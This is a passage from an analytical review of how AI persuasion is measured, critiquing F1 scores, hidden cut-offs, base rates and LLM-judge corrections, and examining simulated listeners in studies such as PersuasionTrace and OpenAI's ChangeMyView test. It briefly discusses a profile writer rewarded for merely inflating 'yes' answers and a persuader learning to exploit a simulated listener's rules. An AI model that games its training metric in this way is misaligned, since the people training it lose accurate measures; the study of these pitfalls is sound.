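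The size of this effect depends on the assumption that the scores of successful replies are as spread out as those of the others. In all 42 conditions of Cacioli's experiment, which used three small models and factual questions, the scores of correct answers were more spread out than those of wrong ones. If the scores of successful replies had 1.67 times the spread of the others, the stronger predictor would have an F1 of about 0.27 at a false positive rate of 1%, because more of the successful replies would have very high scores. A cautious cut-off would then do no harm. Whether scores for view changes behave this way has to be tested, and published results include at least one very low F1 with a respectable AUC.

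### Three predictors, with and without profiles

That result comes from Park and colleagues, whose study is the most detailed comparison of this kind. Their data contains 1,676 ChangeMyView posts by 1,326 people, each of whom had written at least 15 earlier posts or comments on Reddit. They compared three predictors, all much less capable than the best current models. Two are open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The third is GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published.

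The team trained two versions of Llama 8B to supply the predictors with a profile of the post's author, but didn't train the predictors themselves. The first reads the post and writes a search query about something the post doesn't mention that might affect persuasion, such as whether the author puts personal freedom above collective benefit. A search program uses the query to find relevant items in the author's history. The second summarises these items in a few bullet points, and the predictor reads this profile along with the post and the reply.

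The table gives F1 followed by AUC. PAG is an earlier method that separately summarises several items from the history and joins the summaries.

| What the predictor receives besides the post and reply | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.346; 0.568 | 0.328; 0.654 | 0.253; 0.642 |
| Items from the author's history | 0.295; 0.542 | 0.418; 0.664 | 0.132; 0.631 |
| A PAG profile | 0.257; 0.578 | 0.314; 0.635 | 0.083; 0.617 |
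| A profile from the trained system | 0.400; 0.616 | 0.466; 0.683 | 0.279; 0.630 |

Without any history, Llama 8B has the highest F1 and GPT-4o mini the lowest. By AUC, Llama 70B comes first, GPT-4o mini is close behind and Llama 8B is far below both. A reader who looked only at F1 would conclude that the smallest Llama predicts view changes best, when it is the worst at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones. Readers can easily make this mistake because Park, Park and colleagues list F1 without AUC in their headline results for ChangeMyView on *ReCAP*, the project's code page.

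The second row is good evidence that hidden cut-offs are responsible. Adding raw history to the prompt raised Llama 70B's F1 from 0.328 to 0.418 and lowered GPT-4o mini's from 0.253 to 0.132, but neither model's AUC changed by more than 0.011. The history probably made Llama 70B more likely to answer "yes" and GPT-4o mini less likely.

GPT-4o mini's F1 of 0.083 with PAG profiles is the clearest case. Recall is F1 × P / (2P − F1), where P is precision, so the model found 4% of the view changes if every "yes" was right and 7% if only one in ten was. It found more than 7% only if its precision was below 10%. Its AUC was still 0.617, about the same as Llama 8B's best, which came with an F1 of 0.400.

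Profiles from the trained system made both Llama models better at ranking replies, rather than only moving their cut-offs. AUC rose by 0.048 for Llama 8B and by 0.029 for Llama 70B. GPT-4o mini's F1 also rose, from 0.253 to 0.279, but its AUC fell from 0.642 to 0.630. The fall is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the profiles helped it rank replies.

F1 and AUC also rank the search methods for GPT-4o mini differently. With the trained profile writer, the team's own search queries gave the highest F1 of six methods but only the fourth-highest AUC. HyDE, which generates an example of the kind of item needed and searches for similar ones, had the highest AUC (0.645) with an F1 of 0.257. Profiles that listed only demographic traits had an F1 of 0.077 and an AUC of 0.623. Replacing them with the trained profiles more than tripled F1 but raised AUC by only 0.007.

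### The missing base rate

The 6.7% base rate calculated earlier from the average comment counts in Park and colleagues' test data may not apply to the main test. That test uses only top-level comments, which are direct replies to the post. A top-level comment is positive if it earned a delta, and negative if nobody earned one in the thread below it. The paper doesn't give the number of each. holi-lab's *Data*, the research group's guide to the published data set, repeats the averages but doesn't specify whether they cover only top-level comments.

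The published scores suggest that a base rate of 6.7% is too low. The AUC of the bare yes-or-no answers, (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2, can't exceed the AUC of the scores if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Llama 8B's AUC is 0.568, so its recall can be at most 0.135 above its false positive rate. At a base rate of 6.7%, its F1 could then be at most 0.24, but the paper reports 0.346. The same calculation with the profile scores gives a base rate of at least about 20%. This assumes that the team calculated F1 over all replies together and not separately for each post.

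The difference matters because always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.13 at a base rate of 6.7% and 0.33 at 20%. Most of the scores in the table look respectable compared with 0.13, but compared with 0.33, Llama 8B without a profile is barely ahead, Llama 70B without one is slightly behind, and GPT-4o mini is behind in every row. At a base rate just above 20%, Llama 8B would have had to answer "yes" to about four fifths of replies to reach the F1 it got with profiles.

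Assuming a base rate of 20% and bell curves with equal spread, we estimate that GPT-4o mini answered "yes" about 2% of the time with PAG profiles, 11% with no profile and 14% with the trained profiles. If each predictor without a profile used its best cut-off, F1 would be about 0.39 for Llama 70B, 0.38 for GPT-4o mini and 0.34 for Llama 8B, the same order as AUC. These estimates are rough, and the team could replace them with exact figures by publishing the number of "yes" answers.

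### Training a profile writer on F1

Park and colleagues used F1 to train the system as well as to test it. During training, the profile writer produced 16 candidate profiles from each group of history items. The predictor used each profile to judge all the replies to the post, and the resulting F1 was that profile's score. They then trained the writer on pairs of profiles whose scores differed by at least 0.05, making it more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring profile in each pair.

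This can reward a profile that only makes the predictor more likely to answer "yes". Suppose one of a post's 20 replies succeeded. A profile that leads the predictor to answer "no" for all 20 has an F1 of 0, while one that leads it to answer "yes" for all 20 has an F1 of 0.095. The difference exceeds the 0.05 threshold, so the pair would train the writer to prefer the second profile, although neither profile helps the predictor tell which reply succeeded. For a predictor that rarely answers "yes", such as GPT-4o mini, describing authors as open-minded might be an easy way to raise the score.

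One example in the paper fits this explanation, though it doesn't establish a pattern. For the same author, the profile written for GPT-4o mini begins by calling them "likely open to critical thinking and nuanced perspectives", while the one for Llama 8B begins with self-restraint and responsible behaviour. A better test would be to compare yes-rates before and after training, or to give each author someone else's profile and see whether F1 stays high.

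The team calls the metric F1 in the main text but macro-F1 in an appendix, so it is not entirely clear which they used. If macro-F1 means the average over the two classes, the incentive is reversed, since answering "no" to all 20 replies would score 0.49 and answering "yes" to all would score 0.05. Ordinary F1 seems more likely, because GPT-4o mini averaged only 0.16 when the team scored individual history items by the predictions they led to. GPT-4o mini mostly answers "no", so its average would probably be much higher under macro-F1.

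Training on AUC would remove the reward for predicting "yes" more often. AUC requires a score for each reply, which the team already had, since they report AUC for all three predictors.

### The GPT-5 test and the number of authors

Park and colleagues also tried a stronger predictor, GPT-5. Retraining the whole system for it would have cost about ten times as much as for GPT-4o mini, so they reused the search and profile models they had trained for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5's F1 was 0.372 without profiles, 0.168 with raw history and 0.379 with profiles.

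The paper calls GPT-5's gain of 0.007 a conservative lower bound, because profiles trained for GPT-5 might help it more. They might, but the gain is too small to show that these profiles helped. The drop to 0.168 with raw history is much larger and resembles GPT-4o mini's, where AUC hardly changed. The paper gives no AUC for GPT-5, so we can't tell whether the history made the model worse at distinguishing view changes or only less likely to answer "yes". Without that AUC, Llama 8B's F1 of 0.400 with profiles also doesn't show that it predicts view changes better than GPT-5.

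All these scores come from 168 test posts by only 69 authors. If the test set contains about 427 successful comments, as the averages imply, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.64 would extend at least about 0.03 on either side, and probably further because replies to the same author aren't independent. Llama 70B's lead of 0.012 over GPT-4o mini could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 0.086 over Llama 8B is much better supported, and Llama 70B has the higher AUC of the two in every row of the table.

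The test set may also overlap with the validation set. The paper says that no author appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, which contain 1,257, 69 and 69 authors. These add up to 1,395, but the whole data set has only 1,326 authors. The difference is 69, as it would be if the validation and test sets contained the same authors. The longest history in each of these two sets also has 19,583 items. Such an overlap wouldn't mean that the system trained on the test authors, but choices made using the validation set could suit them unusually well.

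### Rescaling reverses a ranking

Freeborn and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B. Because both models belong to the same release, this comparison isolates the effect of size better than one between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. Both models reasoned step by step before giving each rating from 1 to 10. The team converted a rating k into a probability of (k − 1)/9, so ratings of 6 or more passed the 0.5 cut-off and counted as "yes". It then used a small amount of data to rescale the forecasts, without changing the models.

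| Predictor | F1 | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original forecasts | 0.637 | 0.282 | −0.222 |
| Llama 70B, original forecasts | 0.555 | 0.312 | −0.350 |
| Llama 8B, rescaled | 0.765 | 0.236 | −0.022 |
| Llama 70B, rescaled | 0.776 | 0.238 | −0.030 |

The 8B model's F1 was 0.082 higher than the 70B model's before rescaling, but 0.011 lower afterwards. A researcher could therefore use this study to argue either that small models are better at the task or that large ones are.

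The rescaling method comes from *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study of forecasting how conversations end. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by τ, subtracts β and converts the result back to a probability. Dividing by a τ above 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and subtracting β shifts them all up or down. With τ = 2 and β = 0.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 55%. Sicilia and colleagues chose τ and β using about 250 cases with known outcomes.

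Rescaling with a positive τ keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't change AUC. If Freeborn and colleagues used this formula, the 70B model's F1 rose by 0.221 with no change in how it ranked the discussions. That increase is more than twice either model's lead over the other.

Always answering "yes" may have done as well as either model. The base rate of about 64% or 36% mentioned earlier follows from the skill scores if the reference forecast was the base rate b. In that case, dividing the model's Brier score by 1 minus its skill score gives the reference Brier score, which is 0.231 in all four rows. The reference score also equals b(1 − b), so b is about 0.64 or 0.36.

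If 64% of cases are positive, always predicting yes gives an F1 of 0.78, slightly above both rescaled models. If 36% are positive, it gives 0.53, and an F1 of 0.776 would be impressive. But that score would require at least 79% of the predictions to be right, and it is hard to see how rescaled forecasts that accurate could have a worse Brier score than always predicting the base rate. The 36% is closer to the 30% of discussions with a delta in Tan and colleagues' larger data set, but Freeborn and colleagues seem to have used the subset built around successful replies, so a higher rate would not be surprising.

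A base rate of 64% explains the whole pattern. If the original forecasts contained little information, rescaling would move nearly all of them close to 64%, which is above the 0.5 cut-off, so they would count as "yes". F1 would then approach the 0.78 baseline, and the skill score would be close to zero. On this reading, the 70B model's lead after rescaling means only that it came slightly closer to answering "yes" every time.

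The 8B model has the better Brier score both before and after rescaling, but by only 0.002 afterwards. Both models' skill scores are still negative, so the study is poor evidence about which model predicts better. The study doesn't report AUC, which would have shown whether either model could rank the discussions at all.

### Small models trained to forecast

A small model can outperform a larger one if only the small one has been trained for the task. In 2024, Sicilia and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B on conversations with known outcomes and comparing it with Llama 2 70B, which had not received this training. They used eight kinds of conversation, including price negotiations, requests for donations and arguments between Wikipedia editors. None of the tasks was to predict deltas, and the models are now mainly of historical interest.

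On conversations like those in its training data, the small model's Brier score was about 11% better than the large one's. On unfamiliar kinds of conversation, the advantage fell to about 4% when both models had data for rescaling, and to 0.7% without it. In the hardest version of the test without rescaling data, the small model was 7% worse. Training therefore made up for a tenfold difference in size on familiar kinds of conversation, but not reliably on unfamiliar ones. The Brier score is better evidence for this than F1 at a fixed cut-off, although it also depends on calibration, which training can improve without improving the ranking.

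The same study shows that the method of getting a forecast can badly distort a large model's score. When the team used the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to the word "yes", the Brier score was 0.661, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The forecasts were 49 percentage points too low on average, perhaps partly because the team measured the probability of "yes" among all possible tokens rather than only relative to "no". Rescaling reduced the Brier score to about 0.23. When the model stated a probability in words, its score was 0.250 without any correction.

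The errors also varied with the outcome. GPT-4 underestimated unpleasant outcomes, such as personal attacks and refusals to donate, by 11 percentage points on average, and Llama 2 70B underestimated them by about 6. Across all outcomes, both models' estimates were only about 1 point too low. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes models less likely to predict conflict. If so, a cut-off that suits friendly discussions might be wrong for angry ones, even with the same model.

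### Other differences that can look like an effect of size

Differences in prompts are the easiest to overlook. Park and colleagues told predictors without a profile to ignore their own beliefs as a language model and adopt the author's mindset. They told predictors with a profile to adopt it as their identity and decide on that basis, and ended that prompt by repeating the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". Some of the apparent benefit of profiles could therefore come from the wording. Testing the second prompt with an empty or irrelevant profile would show how much.

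The same prompt can affect models differently. The prompt here ends with "or no", so a model that prefers the last option will say yes less often, and Huang found that such preferences vary between models. A model's preference can also change direction with different labels, so reversing the order of the options once doesn't remove every bias.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. A model may decline to impersonate a real person or to discuss a sensitive post, and researchers then have to count the refusal as "no", leave out the case or ask again. Suppose a predictor with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10% refuses a random fifth of cases. At a base rate of 6.7%, counting refusals as "no" lowers its F1 from 0.29 to 0.26. Leaving out the refused cases avoids this drop, but the predictors are then judging different replies. Huang analysed two dilemmas separately because they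 triggered refusals from particular companies' models. Park and colleagues don't report any refusals or explain how they would have handled them.

A model's training data may also have included the test discussions, along with the comments in which posters awarded deltas. Freeborn and colleagues used discussions from 2013 to 2015, which had been public for years before Meta trained Llama 3.1. Larger models generally memorise more of their training text, so this would tend to favour them. Memorisation can't have helped much here, given the negative skill scores, but it could matter for a stronger model. Researchers can check for it by comparing each model's scores on discussions from before and after its training data ends.

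Profiles also complicate the comparison because they suit some predictors more than others. Park and colleagues trained a separate system for each of their three main predictors and found that the predictors benefited from different items in an author's history. The correlation between two predictors' rankings of the same items was never above 0.083. The models may use information differently, or the rankings may be mostly noise. Either way, giving two predictors the same profiles may favour the one the profile writer was trained for, but if each gets its own profiles, the result also depends on how well each profile writer was trained.

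### A fair comparison

A comparison meant to isolate the effect of size should use models from one family with the same post-training. If only the small model was trained on the task, the comparison tests whether a cheap specialized model can replace an expensive general one, which is a useful but different question. All the models should judge the same cases with the same information and wording. Researchers should decide in advance how to handle refusals, and report how many there were.

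Each model should also give a score for every reply, either the probability of "yes" relative to "no" or a numerical rating. Huang found that ratings varied much less with the form of the question than yes-or-no answers did, although that was for moral dilemmas. Scores let researchers compare the models' AUC before choosing a cut-off. Average precision is also useful when view changes are rare.

To compare F1 scores, researchers should choose every model's cut-off by the same rule, using the same number of labelled posts by authors who don't appear in the test. They could choose the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on those posts or match the yes-rates. In the earlier example with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.57, if each predictor flagged its highest-scoring 10% of replies, the stronger one would have an F1 of 0.21 and the weaker one 0.14. Matching yes-rates suits a team with a fixed amount of time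 to read flagged messages.

A third option is to match the false positive rates, using the method in *VAE-Inf*. Researchers score n held-out unsuccessful replies, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 199 replies and a target false positive rate δ of 10%, the cut-off is the 180th score. A new unsuccessful reply then has at most a 10% chance of scoring above it, if it comes from the same kind of data. The method needs no successful replies, which helps when they are rare, but the guarantee is weaker if the replies are to the same few authors.

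The published results should include F1 with the original and the adjusted cut-offs, alongside the yes-rate, the base rate and the always-yes baseline. A large gap between the two F1 scores would show that the original cut-off was the problem. The results should also include Brier scores before and after rescaling, which would show whether the original probabilities were poorly calibrated. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling authors and scoring all models on each sample.

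If a model answers only "yes" or "no", recall and the false positive rate are more informative than F1. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses the lower of a model's accuracies on the two kinds of case, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. On Chen and colleagues' data, this score would be 38% for GLM-4.7 and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which reverses their order under F1. The score penalises a strong preference for one answer but doesn't remove its influence, so it complements an estimate of sensitivity rather than replacing it.

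### The case for F1 without adjustment

There is a good argument against adjusting cut-offs. Many people who use a predictor will write a prompt and read the answers without ever collecting the labelled cases needed to choose a better cut-off. For them, a model that ranks replies well but almost never answers "yes" is a bad predictor of view changes, even if a different cut-off would improve it. The unadjusted F1 score measures the performance they will get. By that standard, GPT-4o mini with PAG profiles, which scores 0.083, is nearly useless.

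This argument holds if users have the same model, prompt and base rate as the study, and if F1 reflects how much each kind of mistake matters to them. A new version of the model or a reworded question can move the hidden cut-off, so the score may no longer apply. Adjustment also takes few labelled cases. Sicilia and colleagues used 250 for rescaling, far fewer than most evaluations need. At a base rate of 6.7%, however, 250 cases would include only about 17 view changes, so the best cut-off would be uncertain.

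The argument is weaker for the uses Park and colleagues have in mind, in which a system chooses the most persuasive of several messages for a particular person. Such a system only needs to rank the messages, which it can do even if it predicts that none of them will change the person's view. AUC is closer to this task than F1, but it also compares replies to different people. The most direct test would measure how often a predictor ranks a successful reply above an unsuccessful one to the same post.

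## Using a predictor in place of human participants

Testing persuaders without human participants saves time and money and avoids some ethical problems. A study of how well a chatbot promotes false claims may leave participants believing those claims. The University of Zurich team also used people who had not agreed to take part.

Evaluators replace people with models in three main ways. A predictor can label real exchanges, such as chatbot logs whose users never rated their opinions. A model can also play the listener, stating its agreement before and after talking to the persuader. Or a model can act as a judge by reading two arguments and picking the more persuasive one.

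### How prediction errors hide a difference in persuasion

Suppose a predictor reads conversations between a persuader and real people, and an evaluator reports its yes-rate as the share of people persuaded. If b is the true share, R is the predictor's recall and F is its false positive rate, then:

measured rate = bR + (1 − b)F

The table applies this formula to the error rates of the predictor in the 1,000-reply example and of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when it played the poster in Chen and colleagues' study. The calculation assumes that these error rates don't change with the true rate.

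| True rate | Measured rate, example predictor (R = 40%, F = 10%) | Measured rate, Gemini (R = 84%, F = 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 75.5% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 75.9% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 76.8% |

A persuader that changes 10% of views is twice as successful as one that changes 5%, but the example predictor's estimates for them are 13% and 11.5%. With Gemini as the predictor, the two estimates differ by less than half a percentage point. A persuader that changes nobody's mind appears to persuade 10% of people with the example predictor and 75% with Gemini.

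Each additional point in the true rate adds only R − F points to the measured rate, which is 0.3 points for the example predictor and 0.09 for Gemini. F1 is a poor guide to how much of a real difference between persuaders a predictor preserves. On balanced data, Gemini has the higher F1, but the example predictor preserves more than three times as much of the difference.

Detecting such a small difference takes a lot of data. By a standard calculation (80% power, 5% significance level), an evaluator who knows the real outcomes needs about 430 conversations per persuader to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%, while an evaluator who relies on the example predictor needs about 7,500.

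### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows R and F, it is possible to work backwards to the true rate. The formula above can be rewritten as F + b(R − F), so:

b = (measured rate − F) / (R − F)

For a measured rate of 13%, this gives (0.13 − 0.10) / 0.30, or 10%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way, using sensitivity (R) and specificity (1 − F).

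Evaluators have to estimate R and F from a calibration set of cases with both a prediction and a known outcome. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models used as judges. It adds a confidence interval and a method for allocating the calibration labels to make the interval as short as possible.

The correction works well when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so R − F was 0.84. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 82 papers 10,000 times and drawing new values of R and F each time, so the intervals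 account for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy as well as differences between papers.

### When the correction fails

No predictor of view changes described so far comes close to that accuracy. When R is close to F, the correction divides by a number near zero, which magnifies every error. With Gemini's rates, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an 11-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply then, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes R is greater than F.

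Small calibration sets cause a similar problem. Suppose the set contains only five view changes and the predictor's true recall is 40%. About a third of the time, the predictor will find one or none of the five, which gives an estimated recall of 20% or 0%. If the measured rate is 11.5% and F is known to be 10%, the corrected rate is then 15% or −15%, instead of the true 5%.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

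When view changes are rare, errors in F matter even more than errors in R. With 950 unsuccessful replies in the calibration set, a false positive rate of 10% has a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected rate anywhere from below zero to 11%. But an error in F shifts the corrected rates of two persuaders by almost the same amount, so the estimated gap between rates of 5% and 10% would stay between 4.7 and 5.3 points. A predictor can therefore be much better for comparing persuaders than for measuring how persuasive each one is.

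A predictor can also be so cautious that its measured rate can't be corrected reliably. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that found about a fifth of the defects in conversations with automated transaction agents. In one test it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a true rate from a measured rate of zero. The paper also estimates that if a judge with this recall flags one case in ten, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed error rates.

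The most serious problem for persuasion research is that error rates can depend on the persuader's style. Suppose two persuaders each change 5% of views, but one writes long messages full of facts, which raise the predictor's false positive rate from 10% to 15%. The measured rate for that persuader is 16.3%, and a correction that assumes a 10% false positive rate gives an estimate of 21%. The evaluator would conclude that this persuader was about four times as persuasive as the other. This could realistically happen when comparing AI with people, because AI persuaders write much longer messages and length alone predicts deltas fairly well.

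*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about harmful posts. If the labelling model makes more mistakes on posts with higher risk scores or larger audiences, error rates from an ordinary validation set give the wrong correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that researchers can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the judge's errors are the same for all of them. The recommender study checked for one such difference because its judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed. It found no sign of favouritism, as the judge's net error was −0.041 for that model and −0.039 for the others.

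A method called PPI++ avoids dividing by R − F. It starts with the rate of view changes in the calibration set and adjusts it:

estimate = calibration rate + λ × (yes-rate in the large set − yes-rate in the calibration set)

The method chooses λ to reduce uncertainty, so a useless predictor gets a λ near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human outcomes. This is safer, but a weak predictor still adds little information. At a base rate of 5%, the correlation between the example predictor's answers and the real outcomes is 0.20. Even with unlimited predictions and the best λ, 1,000 people with known outcomes would give about as much precision as 1,040 people without the predictor. Halving the number of people needed would require a correlation of about 0.7. The calibration cases also have to involve the persuader being tested, so every new model would need new participants.

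### Models that play the listener

All of these corrections need outcomes from real people, which tests with simulated listeners often lack. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (March 2025, last revised May 2026) had one model argue for a claim to another model playing the listener. The listener rates its agreement from 1 to 5 at the start, during the conversation and at the end. In the longer version, the persuader can make up to four arguments, but the conversation stops early if agreement reaches 5. The score is the change in agreement relative to the starting rating, which makes listeners with different initial opinions easier to compare.

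The team used 961 claims about matters of opinion and 817 false claims based on common misconceptions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. Llama and GPT-4o differed much more as listeners, with GPT-4o over 50% more resistant to false claims. When the team added newer models, o4-mini was the most effective persuader and the most resistant listener.

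As a check on whether the ratings were meaningful, 12 graduate students read 125 conversations and judged at each turn whether the listener agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgments matched the listener's own ratings 76% of the time (Cohen's κ = 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the ratings are usually consistent with what the listener writes. The students did not assess whether the arguments would have changed a person's mind.

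The closest thing to such a test is a comparison with Anthropic's 2024 experiment on people. The simulation ranked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2 in the same order as the experiment did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking of three models would match one time in six.

Listeners also sometimes appear persuaded when they have changed the subject. Llama 70B ended up "completely supporting" the claim that if you eat watermelon seeds, watermelons grow in your stomach, but it wrote only that the statement could be a useful teaching tool if presented as a humorous exaggeration. GPT-4o classified the listeners' final messages, and its labels matched the listeners' ratings for 95% of opinion claims and 87% of false claims.

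The team also asked each listener for its initial opinion several more times. Llama 3.3 70B's original rating matched its most common answer for 75% of claims, but Llama 3.1 8B's matched for only 16%. Some of the smaller model's later changes in opinion may therefore be random, and a control conversation on another topic would show how much.

### The listener affects the result

Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models as listeners in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, published in July in the Findings of the ACL. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether social media posts were hateful. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answers. After each of up to four persuasive turns, the researchers asked the model the original question again in a separate prompt and left its answer out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns.

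Robustness is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The table gives each model's average robustness to ordinary arguments across the three subjects, then its robustness on medical questions with and without added statistics.

| Listener | Average | Medical, ordinary arguments | Medical, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
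| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.5 | 17.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.7 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 4.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10.2 |

The same persuader would look weak against GPT-4o mini and almost irresistible against Llama 3.2 3B, which made 82.5% of its view changes at the first persuasive turn. Evaluators also can't choose a realistic listener by size, since Qwen's 7B model was more robust on average than its 72B model.

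These differences matter even if an evaluator uses the same listener throughout, because listeners don't all rank persuaders in the same order. Adding statistics made the medical arguments more effective against four of the models but less effective against Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, so an evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about statistics by choosing a different listener. All of these models are much less capable than the best current ones, and most of the questions have correct answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily a current model would change its stated opinion on a policy.

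### A listener with explicit beliefs

Newer studies try to make the listener respond more like a person. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first collected data from people. In their framework, PersuasionTrace, participants rate their agreement with a statement before talking to GPT-5, after each of its messages, and after the conversation. The paper analyses 255 such conversations.

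In a sample of 84 participants, 44 barely changed their ratings (by 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1), while the other 40 changed theirs by 0.44. An average over all 84 would describe neither group. The ratings in the second group moved early and then drifted partway back, which a test with ratings only at the start and end would miss.

The team's simulated listener stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with probabilities, in which evidence about one statement can change the probability of another. For example, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention spans can support the claim that "social media are making people stupid". The listener handles each message in three steps:

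1. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, splits the message into separate claims. It rates which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction, and how far it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. Fixed equations raise or lower the probabilities in the network. A claim has more effect if it uses the kind of appeal to which this particular listener is susceptible.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

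The researchers compared this listener with an ordinary prompted model and with a model that had the network's structure in its prompt but didn't use the equations. GPT-5.4 rated how human the listener seemed in 50 conversations of each kind, on a scale from 0 to 100. The network listener scored 81.3, real participants 80.0, the ordinary model 64.7 and the model with the structure in its prompt 64.2. These scores reflect only the judgment of GPT-5.4, which is itself a language model.

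A more direct test gave a much smaller difference. On one topic, 76 participants also rated the related beliefs. The team started each simulated listener with one participant's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of other participants who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for each of the other two simulations and 0.151 when one participant's outcome was used to predict another's. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result. The simulations' lower error is unsurprising, because a forecast close to the average usually has a smaller error than one taken from a single person.

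The best evidence for the network comes from a deliberately bad persuader, which just repeats that the statement is true or false. The ordinary model moved 0.076 further on average in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network moved 0.069 less. In one case, the ordinary model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet hardly changed in response to GPT-5's arguments but rose from 0.03 to 0.92 in response to the repetition.

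The team then ranked this persuader against five language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using 405 conversations for each combination of persuader and listener. It ranked second of the six when the listener was the ordinary model, first when the listener was the model with the structure in its prompt, and last when the listener was the network. An evaluator using either of the prompted models would have concluded that repeating one sentence persuades better than most frontier models do.

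This is a strong reason to distrust prompted listeners, but it doesn't show that the network ranks the other five persuaders correctly, because the study didn't test all of them on people. Extending the network also takes a lot of work, since each statement needs its own set of linked beliefs (the team used 27 statements). The network also leaves out trust and threats to a person's identity.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) addresses some of these omissions with a listener that has a hidden psychological profile, which covers its motives, how it resists pressure and how much it trusts the persuader at first. Explicit rules change its resistance and trust over the conversation, and the persuader has to work out the profile from the listener's replies. The system, PersuArena, can train persuaders as well as test them. Realism matters more in training,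 because a persuader could learn to exploit the rules instead of learning what works on people. Moore and colleagues warn that an unrealistic listener can systematically favour the wrong strategies when researchers optimise against it.

### Models as judges of arguments

Asking a model which of two arguments is more persuasive takes much less computing than simulating a conversation. Bozdag and colleagues tried this with pairs of arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, where people's ratings showed which argument had been more persuasive. GPT-4o chose correctly 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 49.3%, when guessing would give 50%. Restricting the test to pairs with a large difference in persuasiveness raised the scores only to about 55%. A model that the team trained to score arguments did no better, at 47.2%. However, its training pairs were written by a model that had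 been told to make one argument in each pair more persuasive.

The team concludes that simulated listeners are a better method than judges. That may be right, but the comparison isn't fair. The judges had to pick the winner of each pair, while the listeners were checked only against the human ranking of three Claude models. Running the listeners on the same pairs would settle the question. The judges did about as well as older models did at picking the winning ChangeMyView reply, and current models may do better at both tasks.

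### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and what replaced it

OpenAI's best-known persuasion test, described in its *o1 System Card* (2024), used human judges. OpenAI collected ChangeMyView posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models write replies to the same posts. The judges saw a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and calculated the chance that a random AI reply was rated higher than a random human one.

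This is essentially an AUC, with AI replies in place of view changes and human replies in place of the rest. OpenAI called it a percentile. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models scored about 80% to 90%, below the 95% that OpenAI would have considered clearly superhuman. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, gives the same range for that model. But the test measured how persuasive replies seemed to evaluators who hadn't written the posts, not how many posters the AI would have persuaded. A model could score 90% even if none of its replies would have earned a delta.

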